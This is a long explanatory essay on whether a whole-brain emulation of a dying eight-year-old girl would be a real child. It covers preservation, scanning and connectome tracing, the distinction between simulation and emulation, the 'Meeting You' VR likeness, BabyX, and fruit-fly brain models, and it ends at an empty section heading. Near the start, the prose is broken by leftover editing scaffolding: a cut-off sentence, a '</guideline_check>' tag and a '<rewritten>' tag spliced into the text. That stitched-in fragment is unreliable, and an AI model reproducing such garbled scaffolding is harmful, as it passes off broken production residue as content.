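# Would a whole-brain emulation of a child be a real child or only a representation of one?

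## The question, the standard case and the order of the checks

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain, build a software model that reproduces the parts and connections behind its behaviour, and run the model. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. Philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about what the result would be, nearly always with an adult in mind. The question here is whether a running copy of a child's brain would be a real child or only a representation of one. A representation stands for a thing without being an instance of it, as a portrait of a girl represents a girl but is not one.

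### The standard case

Suppose a girl of eight is dying in hospital, and her parents have agreed that a team may preserve her brain. Within minutes of her heart stopping, the team starts washing the blood out of her brain and pumping in a chemical fixative, which locks the tissue in place. Some years later a laboratory slices the brain, images every slice, builds a model from the images and runs it. The model exchanges signals with an emulated body that has the girl's height and the gap in her front teeth. The body lives in a virtual copy of the family's house. The figure wakes in the bedroom and asks for her mother. The parents visit most evenings through headsets. The figure beats her father at cards, argues about bedtime, and talks about a beach holiday from the summer before the illness.

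Words like "she" and "her father" come naturally in telling this story, but they already suggest that the emulation is a real child. "The emulated girl" is therefore only a label for whatever is running on the computer.

### From a brain to a running model

People in the field still start from the roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Its working hypothesis was that engineers could emulate a brain using a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, without understanding how the whole brain produces thought.

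The parts that matter most are neurons and synapses. A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when the input is strong enough. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and much of what a brain has learned is stored in those strengths. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion connections, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

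text's source material, and it has been removed.
- The limit on Nectome's plan is kept, along with the reason for it.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Preservation comes first, and it is the stage closest to existing practice. A 2024 review, *Structural brain preservation*, identifies chemical fixation combined with cold storage as the only technique that has demonstrably kept a mammal's connectome intact, possibly for a century or more. But there is little time to begin. In pig experiments by the company Nectome, described in Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026), the tissue looked clean when the washout began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but at around 18 minutes the cells were visibly breaking down. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a 2026 case report, describes a human brain that pathologists reached 20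 hours after death. They could still make out synapses, but the tissue around them was full of small holes. This is why the team is in the next room. Nectome now plans to preserve terminally ill volunteers in Oregon. It would only be preserving them, since the pig work recovered no brain activity and no memory, as Future Timeline (2026) notes.

Scanning destroys the brain, because machines cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) for an electron microscope to image. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, estimates that images of a whole human brain at useful resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or two to three billion one-terabyte drives.

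The next step is tracing, in which software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses to produce the connectome, while people correct its mistakes. This has been the expensive part. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging a single mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for human checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI tracing has since cut the cost of checking to roughly that of imaging. However, the largest piece of human brain in their survey was still about one cubic millimetre. It held some 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

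A connectome records the brain's wiring at a single moment, so the engineers then have to assign dynamics: how readily each cell fires, how strong each synapse is, and how both change with experience. With a laboratory animal, they can record the living brain first and tune the model until it matches. The girl in the standard case left no such recordings, so her engineers would have to infer most of these values from the preserved structure, perhaps with help from chemical labels in the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that structure alone leaves many of the values undetermined. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades, but Davy Deng, a researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, points out that nobody has managed to emulate the worm's brain activity from it.

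Running the model means repeating one operation. If *x*(*t*) is the state of every modelled part at time *t*, and *I* is the input arriving from outside, the computer works out

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),

where *f* stands for all the local rules together. Then it does the same again from the new state, many times for each second of the emulated girl's day.

The last stage is to simulate a body and an environment, which supply the brain's input. Sandberg and Bostrom describe three programs running in a loop. When the emulated girl reaches for a card, the brain emulator sends out motor signals, the body simulator turns them into arm movements, and the environment simulator works out what the arm touches. Sensory signals travel back the other way. The body simulator also has to supply some chemistry, such as the hormones and blood sugar involved in hunger. A mind that is to run for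 long needs all of this, since people cut off from sensation and movement show mental deficits within days. Spinal cords also learn, so if the laboratory scanned only the brain and attached a generic cord, the emulated girl might spend months almost paralysed while brain and cord adapted to each other.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human whole-brain emulation a few decades away. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, thinks it could come sooner if AI speeds up science in general. The argument about what the emulated girl would be doesn't depend on the date.

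### Five questions in one

Sandberg and Bostrom also ranked degrees of success. Near the bottom is a complete list of the brain's parts. Well above it is an "individual brain emulation", whose activity is more like that of the scanned brain than of any other, and which keeps most of its memories and skills. At the top are three further achievements: filling the original's social role, perhaps so well that acquaintances cannot tell the difference; having conscious experience; and being a continuation of the original person. They said it was not obvious how these three relate to one another or to the lower levels, and did not pursue them further. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out consciousness and the survival of personality. That is reasonable in a technical document, but it means that a laboratory could report complete success in the standard case, by the engineers' own measure, and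 the parents would still not know whether the emulation they had been visiting was conscious or was a continuation of their child.

What they want to know, when they ask whether this is a real child, is at least five things:

- Is it a mind?
- Is the world it lives in real?
- Is it a child?
- Is it the same child, the daughter who died?
- Is it a person?

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes an emulated human who puts a hand on a virtual stove. The emulated brain receives signals that correspond to burning and sends out further signals, which make the figure cry out and snatch the hand away. All of that is behaviour, and a good enough model would produce it. Whether it *hurts* is a question about consciousness. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a girl with a burnt hand and presumably is not for a stove.

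Karnofsky thinks that a sufficiently detailed emulation would feel the burn, because what matters is the pattern of information processing and not the material that carries it out. This is a version of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts are organised and interact. Some of its many opponents hold that consciousness needs living tissue or a living body, and that a computer running the right program has neither. Other doubts are about evidence. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist in the McGovern Institute interviews, accepts that a detailed enough simulation could in theory be conscious, but thinks no theory of consciousness is good enough for anyone to trust a measurement of it, especially in a machine.

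The stove also raises a moral question. If the burn hurts, it is bad for the one who was burnt, whether or not it upsets the parents watching. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A person, as the word is used here, is a being with the full moral status of a human individual. Theories differ on what gives a being that status.

Answering one of the five questions doesn't settle the others. Sameness comes first because it may be the most painful question for the parents. Suppose the laboratory starts the model twice, on two computers, in two copies of the house. Each emulated girl remembers the beach holiday and asks for her mother. They can't both be the girl who died, because she was one person, and perhaps neither is. But that is no reason to deny that either of them is a child, and parents who concluded "this is not our daughter" would still have the other four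 questions to answer. An emulated girl could be a child without being the girl who died, as a twin born after her sister's death would be, and she would need looking after just as much.

Other pairs are just as easy to separate. An emulation of a fifty-year-old woman, given the body of an eight-year-old in the virtual house, might have a mind but would hardly be a child. An emulated mouse might be conscious and matter morally without being a person. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. A biological child who explores the virtual house through a headset has a mind whether or not the house is real. If virtual rooms are real, they would still be real if their only occupant were a video-game character with a few recorded lines and no consciousness.

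### Adult arguments and a child's case

Very little of the literature is about children. The best-known book on a society of emulations, *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives them one of the six sections in a chapter on the life cycle. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones to be of the young, who learn better, and he calls emulated children "rare" in his summary of the chapter. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor the same year criticised the book for saying little about them and tried to fill the gap. One of its scenarios is close to the standard case: a cryonics organisation, which stores the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, uploads a child with the parents' consent. The blogger could find only one patient under 21 at Alcor, one such organisation. In Karnofsky's imagined future on Cold Takes,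 the law at first allows copying only from the age of 18, and "digital children" arrive later as blends of two digital parents. Elsewhere children appear only as a comparison. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* uses parents who consent to experimental treatment for a newborn as a model for how someone might consent on behalf of a software copy of a mind.

So most of the arguments have to come from adult cases, and some apply to children better than others. Whether silicon can feel pain has no obvious connection to age, but consent, growth and dependence raise different issues for a child. An adult can ask to be emulated, while others made that decision for the girl in the standard case. An emulated adult who changed slowly would still pass for an adult, but being a child is partly a matter of growing up, and a model with fixed connections might stay eight for ever. Any emulation relies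 on whoever owns the computer, and a child would also need someone to bring her up.

### The order of the checks

The first check should be what the laboratory built, because a program that only imitates the girl's behaviour and a model that reproduces her neurons could hold the same conversation over the same card game. If it built the neuron model, the second check is how accurately the model reproduces her brain. A badly garbled copy might still be somebody, but it would be poor evidence about a working copy of this girl.

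The next and hardest check, worth making only after the earlier ones, is whether running the model produces a mind or just describes one. The best-known argument that it produces a mind is a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial ones. Opponents argue that a mind needs a particular physical make-up. The next checks cover the virtual house, the emulated body and the company the girl keeps, then whether "child" is the right word for her and which child she would be. Personhood comes last because most accounts of it depend on the earlier answers.

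A "no" matters more at some checks than at others. If the running model is not conscious, on most views there is nobody in the bedroom to wrong, and the remaining questions are mainly about the parents. If it is conscious but is not their daughter, almost nothing else changes. The laboratory cannot wait for philosophers to settle these questions, because someone has to decide tonight whether to leave the computer on.

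## Telling a model of a child from a reconstruction of a child's brain

The parents cannot tell from an evening of cards whether they are visiting an imitation of their daughter's behaviour or a model of her neurons. The two differ in how they produce the behaviour. Engineers build an imitation by studying what she did and making a system that produces more behaviour like it. For a model of her neurons, they copy the parts of her brain that caused her behaviour, and the behaviour follows when they run the copy.

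Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics its internal causal dynamics, meaning the way each state brings about the next. They took "emulation" from computing, where one machine can emulate another by reproducing what the other's processor and memory do, without modelling the electricity in the chips. An emulation therefore copies the mechanism only down to a chosen level of detail.

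They also define the distinction formally. The running brain model computes its next state from its input *I* and current state *x*(*t*), so *x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). An observer sees only its output, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)), which in the girl's case is what she says and does. A second system has its own states *X*, state-transition rule *F*, and output rule *G*. It simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting point, give nearly the same outputs. It is an emulation only if *F* also matches *f* when the states of the two systems are paired one to one. A simulation can have the wrong *F* and still produce the right outputs if *G* is chosen well.

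Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could match one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulated girl could then play a different card than the original would have, as long as the original might have played it.

Zanichelli and colleagues sharpen the contrast between simulation and emulation by saying that an emulation behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) draws the same distinction. But *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) treats emulation as a kind of simulation that mimics internal mechanisms. On that usage, parents who are told "it's only a simulation" learn nothing about what the laboratory built. This report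 also uses "simulation" for any computed model that tracks how something behaves, whether or not it copies the mechanism inside. A reconstruction is a system that reproduces the original's mechanism and gets the behaviour from it.

Linssen and Koene use weather forecasting to explain why the mechanism matters in practice. One model might predict tomorrow's rain from statistics about previous days, and another from a detailed simulation of air currents. The two may agree on an ordinary day, but Linssen and Koene expect the mechanistic model to do better in conditions it wasn't fitted to.

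### Likenesses and recordings

In February 2020 the South Korean broadcaster MBC showed *Meeting You*, a documentary in which Jang Ji-sung put on a headset and met a likeness of her daughter Na-yeon, who had died in 2016 at the age of seven. Reuters' *Mother 'reunites' with deceased daughter in virtual reality* reports that the makers modelled the figure on a child actor, using photographs and the mother's memories. The figure asked Jang where she had been, and Jang's hands went through it when she reached out.

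Unreal Engine's *Emotional documentary explores new compassionate possibilities of VR* (2020), an interview with the producers, explains how the figure worked. The studio recorded movements by motion capture and played them in the order of a written scenario. Between clips the figure idled in a loop so the team could wait until Jang was ready. A few actions, such as stroking the figure's hair, triggered reactions, and its gaze adjusted to meet hers. The studio had first tried voice recognition and AI-generated reactions, but removed them because they might fail and there was only one chance to film.

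Nothing in this system corresponded to anything in Na-yeon's brain. It was a representation of her, as a film of an actor playing her would be, and it could do little that the team had not prepared. *'Meeting You' creator on his controversial show* (Lee, 2020) reports that some viewers praised the programme and others found it "emotionally manipulative". That complaint is about how the programme treated its audience and a grieving mother, and a viewer could make it without thinking that the figure had feelings.

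A program trained on recordings would be much harder to tell from an emulation. Suppose the parents in the standard case had given a company their daughter's videos, voice messages and school exercise books, and the company had trained a language model on them. The model could answer questions that nobody had scripted. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a similar case, a language model trained on someone's diary, and class it as a simulation. If a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, and so do a few hundred hours of home video.

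Researchers have tested something similar with "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the questions from 19 new studies to both the participants and their twins. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were on the scale, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.746 for a model that had only 14 demographic facts about each person. Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. That correlation averaged about 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone, so the personal detail helped on this measure.

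*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a more favorable result from earlier work on the same participants, whose digital twins gave answers that were 71.7% accurate. That is about 88% of the accuracy people reach when they answer the same questions twice. The two results are compatible because a program can get close to most people's answers by staying close to the average person's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality questionnaires, where low average error was often no evidence that a model had captured the individual.

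A stronger model with richer recordings might do far better, and might one day fool the girl's own family. Training it hard enough on her behaviour might even push it towards something like her brain's organisation, but establishing that would require examining the model's internal structure, not just its conversation.

### BabyX

BabyX is an animated infant that looks about 18 months old and takes input from visitors through a webcam and microphone. Mark Sagar developed it with colleagues at the University of Auckland and at Soul Machines, a company he co-founded. Unlike the likeness of Na-yeon, it includes a simple model of a brain.

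*Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation*, an article by BabyX's developers, describes how simulated nerve cells drive simulated facial muscles, which pull on a model of skin and fat. Commands reach those cells through a model of the facial nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Commands for emotional expressions such as crying come from older circuits deep in the simulated brain, and commands for learned movements come from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Other modules represent the basal ganglia, which select actions, and the hypothalamus, which releases virtual hormones. Virtual dopamine affects BabyX's movement, learning and blink rate. Users can change its temperament by adjusting the levels of such chemicals.

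BabyX's emotional system is built on simple stimulus-response rules for six states: interest, joy, fear, anger, distress and startle. BabyX is more than a list of rules because these states alter the levels of eight virtual chemicals, which then alter everything else. For instance, cortisol speeds up the heart and breathing, and norepinephrine makes movements jerkier. Stress lowers the threshold of a brainstem circuit that produces the muscle pattern of crying. If the demonstrator walks off, BabyX may become more and more distressed, depending on its level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding.

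BabyX also learns. At first its face moves randomly. When a person copies a movement, the model links its own muscle activity to the sight of the other face, and simulated dopamine strengthens the link, so the person's expression can later trigger the same one in BabyX. The developers also connected its motor neurons to the bat in the video game Pong. BabyX flailed until it happened to hit the ball, which counted as a reward, and in time it moved the bat to where the ball was going. It also uses a basic memory for events to predict what comes next.

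All of this is schematic. The developers call BabyX a "large functioning sketch" and accept that even a mouse's brain is far more complex. They have mainly used it to study parents, because psychologists can make BabyX behave differently on demand, which they cannot do with a real baby. *Digital infant in world-first psychology research* (University of Auckland, 2024) reports that researchers were looking for 80 caregivers of toddlers to play puzzles with it. *Modulating Joint Coordinated Engagement between Caregivers and an AI-Driven Simulation* (Bednarski, Henderson and Sagar, 2025) reports that caregivers do adjust their behaviour to its cues. Soul Machines, the company behind BabyX, went into receivership in February 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *Soul Machines in receivership*).

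The developers have thought about harm more than most people who build animated characters. When Sagar offered to demonstrate BabyX's response to pain at a graphics conference in 2015, a mostly professional audience reacted as if he were about to hurt a baby. The developers worry that someone who mistreats BabyX could carry the habit over to real infants. Evidence from violent video games is contradictory, but they prefer caution because BabyX looks realistic and sits close to the user. They also worry that people who have lost a baby or cannot have one might become attached to something that cannot return the feeling. They therefore limited access to BabyX at Soul Machines to themselves and participants in supervised experiments.

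The philosopher John Danaher has argued that if a robot behaves roughly as a human or animal does, that is reason enough to give it the same moral status, since behaviour is our main evidence of feeling in anyone. The BabyX team disagree, and compare BabyX with the simplest of Soul Machines' commercial avatars, which ran on hand-written rules, such as looking worried when the user is angry. Some users feared they had hurt the avatar's feelings. The developers think it plainly had none, because they could read its code, which contained no goals, no learning and almost no internal state. BabyX has goals, learning and internal state, and its emotions involve a simulated body. The team conclude that BabyX does not have moral status yet, but that a later version might deserve the consideration due to a rat or a mouse, and they recommend that an ethics committee review the question from time to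 time.

A company that sells avatars has an obvious interest in that verdict. The argument is still a good reason not to judge by behaviour alone, because it compares two systems that are similarly convincing but work very differently. However, it assumes that feeling depends on how a system is organised, which opponents of functionalism deny.

### From anybody's brain to hers

A step beyond BabyX would be a full-sized brain that isn't a copy of any particular person's, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a "species generic" emulation. It would show the whole range of typical human behaviour and could learn whatever a human can. A generic eight-year-old might pick up card games quickly and cry when hurt, but it would have no memories of a beach holiday. Size alone isn't enough to make a simulation an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large computer clusters have already run simulations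 approaching the scale of a human brain, but with much simplified neurons and mainly to test the hardware. By their definition, even a minimal emulation has to meet requirements on such things as its wiring and how its connections change with experience, though meeting them doesn't show that the model is accurate.

A scan of the girl's brain, by contrast, holds much that was particular to her, but stored images do nothing, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count a scan as an emulation. It becomes part of a reconstruction when engineers turn the images into working components and run them, as they do in the standard case. A brain grown in software from an emulated embryo is even further from a reconstruction, because it would copy the process that builds a brain and would have no scanned original to match.

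These systems are ordered roughly by how much of the brain's mechanism they copy, from least to most. The order does not reliably predict how convincing each would be. The program trained on the girl's recordings would pass for her far better than BabyX would, and quite possibly better than an early, crude emulation of her own brain.

### Three crying infants

Given these definitions, we can test a system by checking whether it responds to new situations and to damage as the original would, and for the same internal reasons. Imagine three infants on three screens, each of which cries when its mother leaves the room. The first runs on a script that plays a clip of crying whenever the camera stops detecting her face. The second is BabyX. The third is an emulation of one real infant's brain.

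The mother can create a new situation with the "still face", a procedure from developmental psychology in which she keeps looking at the baby but stops reacting. Real babies find this stressful. The scripted infant carries on happily because her face is still in view. BabyX might well become upset, since the expressions and tones of voice that activate its reward circuits have stopped, though this would depend on details of the model. The emulated infant should become upset if the original would have, and in the same way, perhaps by looking at the ceiling and sucking a fist.

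Damage is a more revealing test. If someone deletes the crying rule from the script, the crying stops and nothing else changes. In a real brain, the effects of damage depend on the anatomy. *Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation* notes that after a stroke in certain motor areas, patients cannot produce an even smile on purpose but still smile normally at a joke, because the two kinds of smile reach the face by different routes. BabyX has a version of both routes, so if an engineer cut the one from the cortex, BabyX ought to lose its learned smiles and keep its happy ones. Its developers suggest using such "synthetic lesions" to check the model. The same cut in the emulated infant should have the same effect, along with whatever smaller problems come from losing those particular cells.

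A programmer could keep patching the script, adding a rule for still faces and then a setting called "stroke" that switches off the deliberate smile. The test therefore has to cover the internal reasons for behavior as well. The smile disappears in the patched script because the programmer read about stroke patients, while in the emulation it disappears because the signal no longer gets through. Engineers can check which is happening, since they can inspect every state of a running program.

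The script fails the test. BabyX passes a small part of it, as a rough reconstruction of a few circuits that most infants share. BabyX and a real baby both cry because of stress, but the causes differ at the level of cells. Whether they cry for the same reasons therefore depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level, further detail stops affecting the larger pattern. They concede that whole-brain emulation is not feasible if no such level exists. Where that level lies and how to measure the match are questions about fidelity.

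In the standard case the girl is dead, so nobody can put her in a new situation and compare her behavior with the emulation's. Her parents can say what she would probably have done, and neurologists can say what a given injury does to most children. Linssen and Koene think that even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient for judging an emulation. They add that a good copy keeps the original's weaknesses, so if the girl was dyslexic, the emulated girl should be too. They also expect the upload itself to change a person's needs and personality, so a moodier daughter would not prove that the laboratory had copied her badly. There is no reason to hesitate before damaging a script, but there is before deliberately injuring a running copy of a child's brain, so the laboratory would do better to test its lesions on small, isolated circuits.

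Even if the emulated girl passes, the laboratory has shown only that it copied the mechanism, not that the copy has a mind. In Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking, having a mind is a separate achievement. Linssen and Koene assume that a sufficiently detailed emulation would have sensations. Koene (2025) is more explicit in *From Structure to Self*, saying that what counts as success depends heavily on one's philosophy of mind and that the assumptions behind emulation fit broadly with functionalism. Someone who agrees with the philosopher John Searle that simulating a process does not duplicate it could accept every result from the laboratory and still deny that the emulated girl feels anything.

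Failing the test would not settle the matter either. The program trained on the girl's recordings is not a reconstruction of her brain. This shows that any mind it had would work differently from hers, but it doesn't prove that the program has no mind. If the emulation passed, the parents would know only that the emulated girl's arguments about bedtime come from a working copy of the circuits that used to produce them in their daughter.

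## Checking how faithful a reconstructed brain is

Copies that reproduce the right mechanism can still differ in how accurately they do so. Linssen and Koene use "fidelity" to mean how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the person it copies. There is no human emulation to measure, so the best evidence on how to check one comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Researchers have mapped its whole brain synapse by synapse, used the map to simulate the brain on a computer, and compared the simulation with living flies.

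### From sugar to feeding

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the connectome of one adult female. They used one of the simplest descriptions of a neuron that biologists take seriously, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model. Each neuron has a voltage. Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards a resting value in between. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and starts again from rest. In symbols,

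d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*,

where *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V* is the resting value of −52 millivolts, *g* is the input from other neurons, and *T* is a time of 20 milliseconds that sets the speed of the leak. The threshold is −45 millivolts. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps by an amount *w* and then fades within a few milliseconds.

The connectome enters the model through *w*. Shiu and colleagues calculated *w* by multiplying the number of synapses between the two neurons by 0.275 millivolts, and made it negative if the upstream neuron inhibits others. With these values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron, so a neuron normally needs several inputs close together in time.

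The microscope images do not directly show whether a neuron excites or inhibits other neurons. Software had predicted from the images which neurotransmitter, or signalling chemical, each neuron releases, and the team used those predictions to give each neuron a plus or minus sign. They took the threshold, leak and delays from earlier fly research and used the same values for all 127,400 neurons.

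When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its base. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to between 45 and 455 neurons, depending on the strength of the stimulus, and reached MN9. This result was partly built in, because the team had set the model's one adjustable number, the strength of a single synapse, so that sugar would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. But the result also depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection weights, and in only 1 run out of 100 when the team shuffled the weights at random.

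The stronger evidence comes from predictions the team checked in living flies. They bred flies in which light switches on one chosen type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that activating 11 of the 106 types they tried would lift it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, 4 lifted it anyway. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 92. Finding 10 of the 14 types that work, with only one false positive, is better evidence of the model's accuracy. Across all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

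One prediction was surprising because earlier work had suggested that the neurons involved, a little-studied group of taste neurons, attract flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding except when the sugar was strong, and real flies behaved the same way. However, the prediction depended on treating the neurotransmitter glutamate as always inhibitory, although in flies it can also excite neurons. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory instead, the model no longer showed the suppression.

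The model's failures are just as useful. Switching a cell type called Usnea on or off strongly affects feeding in real flies but did not in the model. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. When they disrupted neuropeptide production in those cells, real flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Another cell type, Phantom, seems to promote feeding by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are all silent until stimulated, so there is no inhibition to lift.

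None of the living flies in these experiments was the one on the microscope slides, so the results show that the model works like a fly in general, but not that it works like that particular fly. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as a bias towards turning left, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. The girl's parents would care a great deal whether an emulation had her own habits.

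### A body for the fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of the model controlling a virtual fly. The fly follows a taste trail towards banana slices, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. According to the announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure may come from the light experiment alone, since accuracy across all the tests was 91%.

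The reported neuron counts also vary. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives "over 125,000", and the company's own technical account gives about 140,000. The published model has 127,400 neurons, the number people had finished checking in the version of the map it used.

That technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the announcement and describes the work as an integration of existing brain and body models. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into sensory neuron activity, updates the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The activity spreads through the model to neurons that trigger grooming in real flies, and when those fire, the virtual body grooms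 itself.

But separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies walking, move the fly's joints, while the brain model controls such things as speed and turning. It does this through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Eon's team picked these neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one would act. The team compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The fly also has a visual system, which the team calls "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

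| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured in one fly's brain |
| Shape of the body | Measured in an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Inferred by software, then simplified to one sign per neuron |
| Threshold, leak and delays | Taken from earlier studies and assumed to be the same in every neuron |
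| Strength of a single synapse | Fitted, as one number for the whole brain |
| Link from brain activity to speed and turning | Added by engineers, by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Added by engineers, through training on real flies |

The last two rows matter because training can make almost any brain model look good. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a fly's virtual body to the connectome of a roundworm, an animal with 302 neurons and no legs. They placed a network between the two and trained it until the legs copied the movements of real flies. The hybrid walked realistically, but nothing in a worm's wiring is for walking on six legs, so the realism came from the training. According to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, Brunton and colleagues conclude from this that a model is not an emulation unless its parts keep their biological meaning.

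Eon's fly does better by that criterion than the sphinx, because the neurons that start its grooming and feeding also do so in real flies. Its walk, however, is not evidence about its brain. Others use fly wiring without claiming to copy a fly. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, use it as the structure of a controller for reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. One programmer connected a simulated fly network to the video game Doom and designed the link between particular cells and commands such as shooting, according to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*.

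The Doom player used a new map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, put the number of connections at 125 million. Making the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

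Unlike the map behind Eon's fly, this one includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A future model could therefore trace commands much closer to the muscles before engineers had to invent the remaining steps. This could matter a lot, because The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes evidence that flies control much of their behaviour through local circuits spread around the nervous system rather than through central control. A model that used only a few hand-picked outputs from the brain would miss most of this local activity.

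The 2024 model does not yet meet even the standard for a "minimal" emulation set by Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. It reconstructs the fly's connectome, but its neurons are generic and have no internal structure. It also lacks several interacting systems of chemical signals, and its connections don't grow or disappear.

### What the wiring leaves out

Synaptic strength is the first thing missing. Electron microscopes show where the synapses are but reveal very little about the molecules in them, such as the receptors that determine how strongly a signal acts. Shiu and colleagues instead counted synapses and treated them all as equally strong. That was good enough for feeding and grooming, which every fly does in much the same way. It would work much less well for a memory of a particular beach holiday, which probably depends on differences in strength between synapses that look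 alike.

Engineers can sometimes infer missing values from what a circuit does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the fly's visual system in which researchers kept the measured wiring fixed and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion in film clips. The adjusted network reproduced known properties of real visual neurons. This works for vision because researchers know what the correct output is. They could tune the girl's memory circuits to produce the correct holiday only if they already had a record of it, and they would then be writing the memory in rather than recovering it.

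Even the synapse counts contain mistakes. Linssen and Koene cite signs that a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain had missed some connections. They suggest that such errors in a person's reconstruction could erase or distort memories, leaving the emulation with a form of amnesia. The emulated girl might be cheerful but remember nothing of the summer before she fell ill.

A wiring map also leaves out most chemical signalling. Neuropeptides can act for much longer than ordinary signals at a synapse, and a brain may use hundreds of different ones, including the bonding hormone oxytocin. The same wiring can produce different behaviour under different chemical conditions, which is why a hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same drop of sugar. Eon Systems acknowledge that their simulated fly has almost none of this chemical signalling. An emulated girl with her original wiring but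 no working chemistry might recognise her mother without being comforted by her.

The third omission is the set of rules by which synapses change. Researchers can work out some of these rules by combining a map with other evidence. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led from Columbia University did this for part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, producing the most complete mechanistic model yet of learning in a vertebrate brain. Newer microscopy methods that swell the tissue can also label some of the proteins at a synapse, which would help researchers determine its strength and chemistry. But researchers are still far from being able to use dead tissue to derive a rule for how a living synapse will respond to new experience.

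### A brain that is still changing

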